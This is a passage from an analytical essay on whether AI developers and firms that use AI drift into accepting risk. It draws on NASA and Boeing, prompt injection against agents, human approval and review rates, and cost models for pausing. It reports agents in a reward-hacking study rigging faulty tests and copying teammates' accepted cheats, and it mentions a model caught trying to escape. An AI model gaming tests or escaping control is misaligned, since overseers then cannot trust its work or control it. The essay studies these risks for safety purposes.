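This was an easier case than the one Shlegeris had in mind, because withdrawing an internal research model does not cut off paying customers, and the damage to another company made the incident hard to dismiss. His prediction has not been tested on a widely used commercial model that its developer catches trying to escape before it has harmed anyone.

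### Differences from NASA and Boeing

NASA's engineers could measure O-ring damage in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a design that allowed none. An AI developer seldom has a design that predicts exactly how a model will behave, so staff may disagree about whether an odd action is a fault. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift more likely. It also makes drift harder to prove, because there may be no earlier standard to measure it against. Researchers would do best to start with clear limits, such as a ban on internet access from a sandbox, and check how staff responded each time a model crossed one.

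Competition may also make a pause less effective in AI than in aviation. Boeing designed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, but grounding it would have removed the danger of another MAX crash whatever Airbus did. If one AI developer pauses, another may build an equally dangerous model.

Suppose four developers each add half a percentage point to the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and pausing would cost each of them $3 billion. If one developer paused while the others carried on as before, it would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion, so the pause would be worthwhile. If the other three sped up and restored four-fifths of the risk this removed, the pause would prevent an expected loss of only $1 billion, which is less than its cost. If all four paused, they would prevent an expected loss of $20 billion at a total cost of $12 billion.

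If rivals would create most of the same risk anyway, a company can have a sound reason to require more evidence before it pauses. But the same reasoning can lead every company to continue when all of them should stop. The reasoning also depends on a guess about what rivals would do, and a company that wants to continue has a motive to guess that they would replace most of the risk it removed by pausing.

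AI developers are also more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were, and several publish warnings about their own technology. Barkett and colleagues accept that this is a real difference but doubt that it is enough. The loss of the shuttle Columbia supports their doubt, because NASA's managers knew what had happened to Challenger.

Recognizing the pressure to find a model safe helps only if it changes who makes that judgement or what follows from it. Karnofsky saw that Anthropic's old policy put its staff under this pressure. One remedy would have been to have people outside the company make the judgement. Anthropic instead mostly removed the automatic consequence of an unfavourable finding. It kept one check on the argument it has most reason to abuse. If rivals' behaviour plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both agree, as well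 as the chief executive.

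## Heavy users of AI and the cost of doing without it

Firms that use AI, which far outnumber those that build it, may also be coming to treat unsafe practices as normal. The security researcher Johann Rehberger made this argument in his December 2025 essay "The Normalization of Deviance in AI", which discusses AI agents that read web pages, emails and files and then act on them. An attacker can hide instructions in this material (prompt injection), and the agent may follow them. Usually nothing goes wrong, so firms give their agents more power and drop human checks. Rehberger wrote that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

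The software developer Simon Willison (2025) publicized the essay because he had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it did serious economic harm. He also predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026.

Rehberger's point about evidence is sound. Every shuttle flight tested the O-rings, so each safe return was at least weak evidence about them, but a year without a successful attack may mean only that nobody tried. His other claim, that users lower their guard over time, needs to be tested with data, some of which the makers of coding agents have.

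### Approvals, interruptions and a planted danger

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. It originally asked the user before each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

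Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that people had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruptions show that somebody was watching, but people also interrupt to change their instructions, so we can't tell from the figures how many dangers users caught.

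A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), measured that directly. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, a clearly dangerous command appeared in a request for approval. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

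The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, testers who had seen 50 requests may simply have been people who clicked quickly. Even so, 13.6% is so low that approving each step seems to have been a weak safeguard from the start. Human review added little to the automated check, because testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

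Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of requests in ordinary use. This does not necessarily mean that they are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do use their judgement when a decision seems important.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026 for most individual and small-team plans. Willison (2026) agreed that it was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wanted more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic had tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But repeats of the same attack probably give similar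 results, and if only the 72 distinct attacks count as independent, the bound rises to about 4%. Neither bound applies to new attacks designed to defeat auto mode. The test is still better evidence than a year without incidents, because the firm was deliberately looking for failures.

### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed changes to its code). By the end of the study, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many as before the order, and AI had written about 90% of them.

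| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold, so reviewers were examining more than twice as many as before, but the number that no human reviewed had grown roughly ninefold. The company had chosen to measure completed changes per engineer, which showed none of this.

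He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers did not have to fix AI-written code unusually often. Those measures miss security holes and slow-building faults, the problems Rehberger worried about. The company may have learned that much human review was unnecessary, or it may have been accumulating faults it had not yet found.

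Some of the shift was deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. A deliberate change differs from a standard that slips unnoticed, although the company would also have had to decide how much human review was enough.

Open-source AI projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with them. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so it may reflect who submitted the changes more than whether AI wrote them.

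### Do people check less after good results?

Records from real firms can't show whether good results make people stop checking, because the tools, tasks and workload change at the same time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI that argued for a particular answer. The AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

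When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, at least as often as the one that was always right. Participants generally relied on the AI heavily from the first conversations, and did so less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

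Participants trusted the AI at first and needed bad news to become careful, whereas in the usual account of drift, trust builds with each success. A firm whose faulty code will not fail for another year is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

Jones and colleagues measured whether people adopted an answer, but not whether they checked it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) did observe checking, and found that participants looked at intermediate results less often in the second half of a session, while their trust in the AI rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale over the session. They were also hurrying to finish, so tiredness could explain the decline in checking as well as trust does. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that checking may be a routine habit with little connection to trust, a connection that earlier research had not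 tested directly in everyday chatbot use.

The remedy depends on the explanation. Tired reviewers need fewer, more important decisions, while overconfident ones need to see the AI's mistakes. An experiment could distinguish fatigue from overconfidence by giving all reviewers the same amount of work, varying only the number of visible errors, and then planting a fault.

### When agents copy accepted cheating

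Experienced developers also save time by assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what AI agents do when a test is wrong. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, along with instructions not to cheat and to report a problem it could not solve.

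When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, for instance by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. In teams, agents could read a record of one another's submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. When honest agents gave a warning before the cheat was labelled in the record, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came after the cheat had been labelled as accepted.

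The accepted cheat worked somewhat like a precedent at NASA, where one formal acceptance shaped later reviews. But the agents changed their behaviour at once rather than in many small steps, and there is a simpler possible explanation, since the record gave them a working method as well as apparent permission. The habit also did not always last. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

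Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. The results therefore can't show how common such cheating is in ordinary firms. But one accepted fault can spread to most of a team of agents, so a firm should be wary of treating their agreement as many separate checks.

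### What withdrawal costs

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from those days. About 13% described depending on the model for work or similar tasks, and about 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. One user with a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow".

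The posts came from only 381 accounts that used a protest hashtag, so they do not show how many of ChatGPT's users were affected. They also describe what users lost without measuring it. Users' dependence on GPT-4o did not keep it available permanently. The protests delayed its withdrawal by about six months, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

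OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August because it had a newer product, not because of an emergency, so we can't tell from this episode whether the company would have restored a model it thought dangerous. But users' attachment could make it harder to withdraw a model for safety reasons, and the model's own behaviour could strengthen that attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

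At the company that doubled its output, He et al. roughly estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, so losing the tools would cut output by about a third if people could still work as they used to. They might not be able to. The researchers mention that long reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to check its work, although they cite a conceptual paper for this rather than measurements. The company would also lose the automated reviewer that now examines most of its code.

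Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That shows heavy use, but a user with a good substitute would lose little if the tool disappeared. A firm could switch its agents off for a day to find out what it would lose without them.

### A worked example of growing dependence

Suppose a payments company and many other firms in the same country begin using AI agents. At each stage, somebody warns that the agents may have a dangerous fault. The choice is whether to halt them for a month while engineers investigate. The agents can also be inspected while they keep running, and we assume for simplicity that an inspection always finds a fault if there is one. As before, the stopping threshold is the cost of stopping divided by the possible loss.

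All the figures are invented. The first three rows cover only the company's own costs and losses, and the last three cover those of everyone in the country if the whole country halted its agents.

| Stage | Cost of stopping | Possible loss | Cost of inspecting | Stop above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, trial | $1 million | $100 million | $100,000 | 1% | 0.10% |
| Company, routine use | $20 million | $1 billion | $500,000 | 2% | 0.05% |
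| Company, heavy dependence | $200 million | $4 billion | $2 million | 5% | 0.05% |
| Country, trial | $2 billion | $200 billion | $50 million | 1% | 0.03% |
| Country, routine use | $40 billion | $8 trillion | $500 million | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Country, heavy dependence | $2 trillion | $40 trillion | $5 billion | 5% | 0.01% |

The company's threshold for stopping rises from 1% to 5% because the cost of stopping grows faster than the possible loss. If a warning implies a 3% chance of disaster, the company should stop during routine use but carry on once it depends heavily on AI. An engineer who gave the same warning both times would probably feel that standards had slipped, even though managers had applied the same rule correctly.

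The country's threshold for stopping falls at first. As many firms adopt the same few models, a single fault could affect all of them at once, so the possible loss grows faster than the cost of stopping. The threshold later rises because most of what a fault could damage is already exposed, while stopping keeps getting more expensive as people forget the old methods and firms dismantle the old systems. With other figures, the threshold could keep falling.

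During routine use, the company should stop when the chance is above 2%, and the country when it is above 0.5%. A warning that implies a 1% chance would therefore justify a national halt, even though each company would still have sound financial reasons to continue. This can happen without anyone's standards drifting, and more vigilant managers would not fix it. Closing the gap would require liability or regulation that makes companies count the losses they impose on others.

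### Rational change or drift?

The heavily dependent company's stakes justify stopping at a 5% chance of disaster, so refusing to stop even at 10% would be drift. A more likely mistake is to update the cost of stopping but not the possible loss. Managers can see the cost of stopping in each month's sales, but they have no such record of a disaster that has not happened. If the company compared its current $200 million cost of stopping with the $100 million loss it had estimated during the trial, it would conclude that no evidence could justify a halt. It would then be accepting more danger without anyone having decided to, and each manager might think the reasoning was careful.

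Refusing an inspection that takes little effort is still a better sign of drift than refusing to stop, since growing dependence never raises the threshold for inspecting in this example. By this test, the fall in human review at the company that doubled its output is ambiguous, because reviewers' time had become scarcer and the company had added automated checks. If humans still carefully reviewed the riskiest changes, such as those affecting passwords or payments, the company may have been using reviewers' time well. If review had fallen just as much for those changes, drift would be more likely. Figures that combine all changes cannot distinguish these two cases.

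A company could also run the same drill every year, giving staff a realistic but harmless alarm of fixed strength. An outside reviewer would record the current cost of stopping and the possible loss from carrying on, and only then see whether staff inspected, paused or carried on. If staff paused in the first year but not in the third, and the ratio of cost to loss was unchanged, they would have come to require stronger evidence before pausing. The drill works only if staff believe the alarm is real, which becomes less likely each time.

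### Paying for backups and closer checks

Dependence can also make people more careful, because they have more to lose. The payroll company Gusto, for example, adopted Claude Code's auto mode because its engineers were tired of approving requests and had been tempted to bypass the checks altogether. Auto mode now blocks something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

A better check can encourage heavier use, though. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed about an eighth as many dangerous commands as people did. If a firm responded by letting its agents take eight times as many equally risky actions, about as many dangerous ones would get through as before.

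A backup works differently, because it lowers the cost of stopping. Suppose the heavily dependent company could switch to another system, cutting the cost of a month's halt from $200 million to $50 million. Its threshold would fall from 5% to 1.25%. If it faced a 3% chance of a $4 billion loss, it would stop at a cost of $50 million instead of carrying on with an expected loss of $120 million. If the company expected such a warning once every five years, the backup would be worth about $14 million a year, not counting its value in an ordinary outage.

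Even without regulation, the company has a reason to pay for that backup, which is the strongest point in favour of the optimistic view. It has less reason to pay for protection against losses that fall on its customers or on other firms. The backup must also not share the main system's faults. A second model from another developer would help if the first became unavailable, but both might be vulnerable to the same prompt injection. Older software and trained staff would be safer for the most important work, if the staff practised often enough to remember how to do it.
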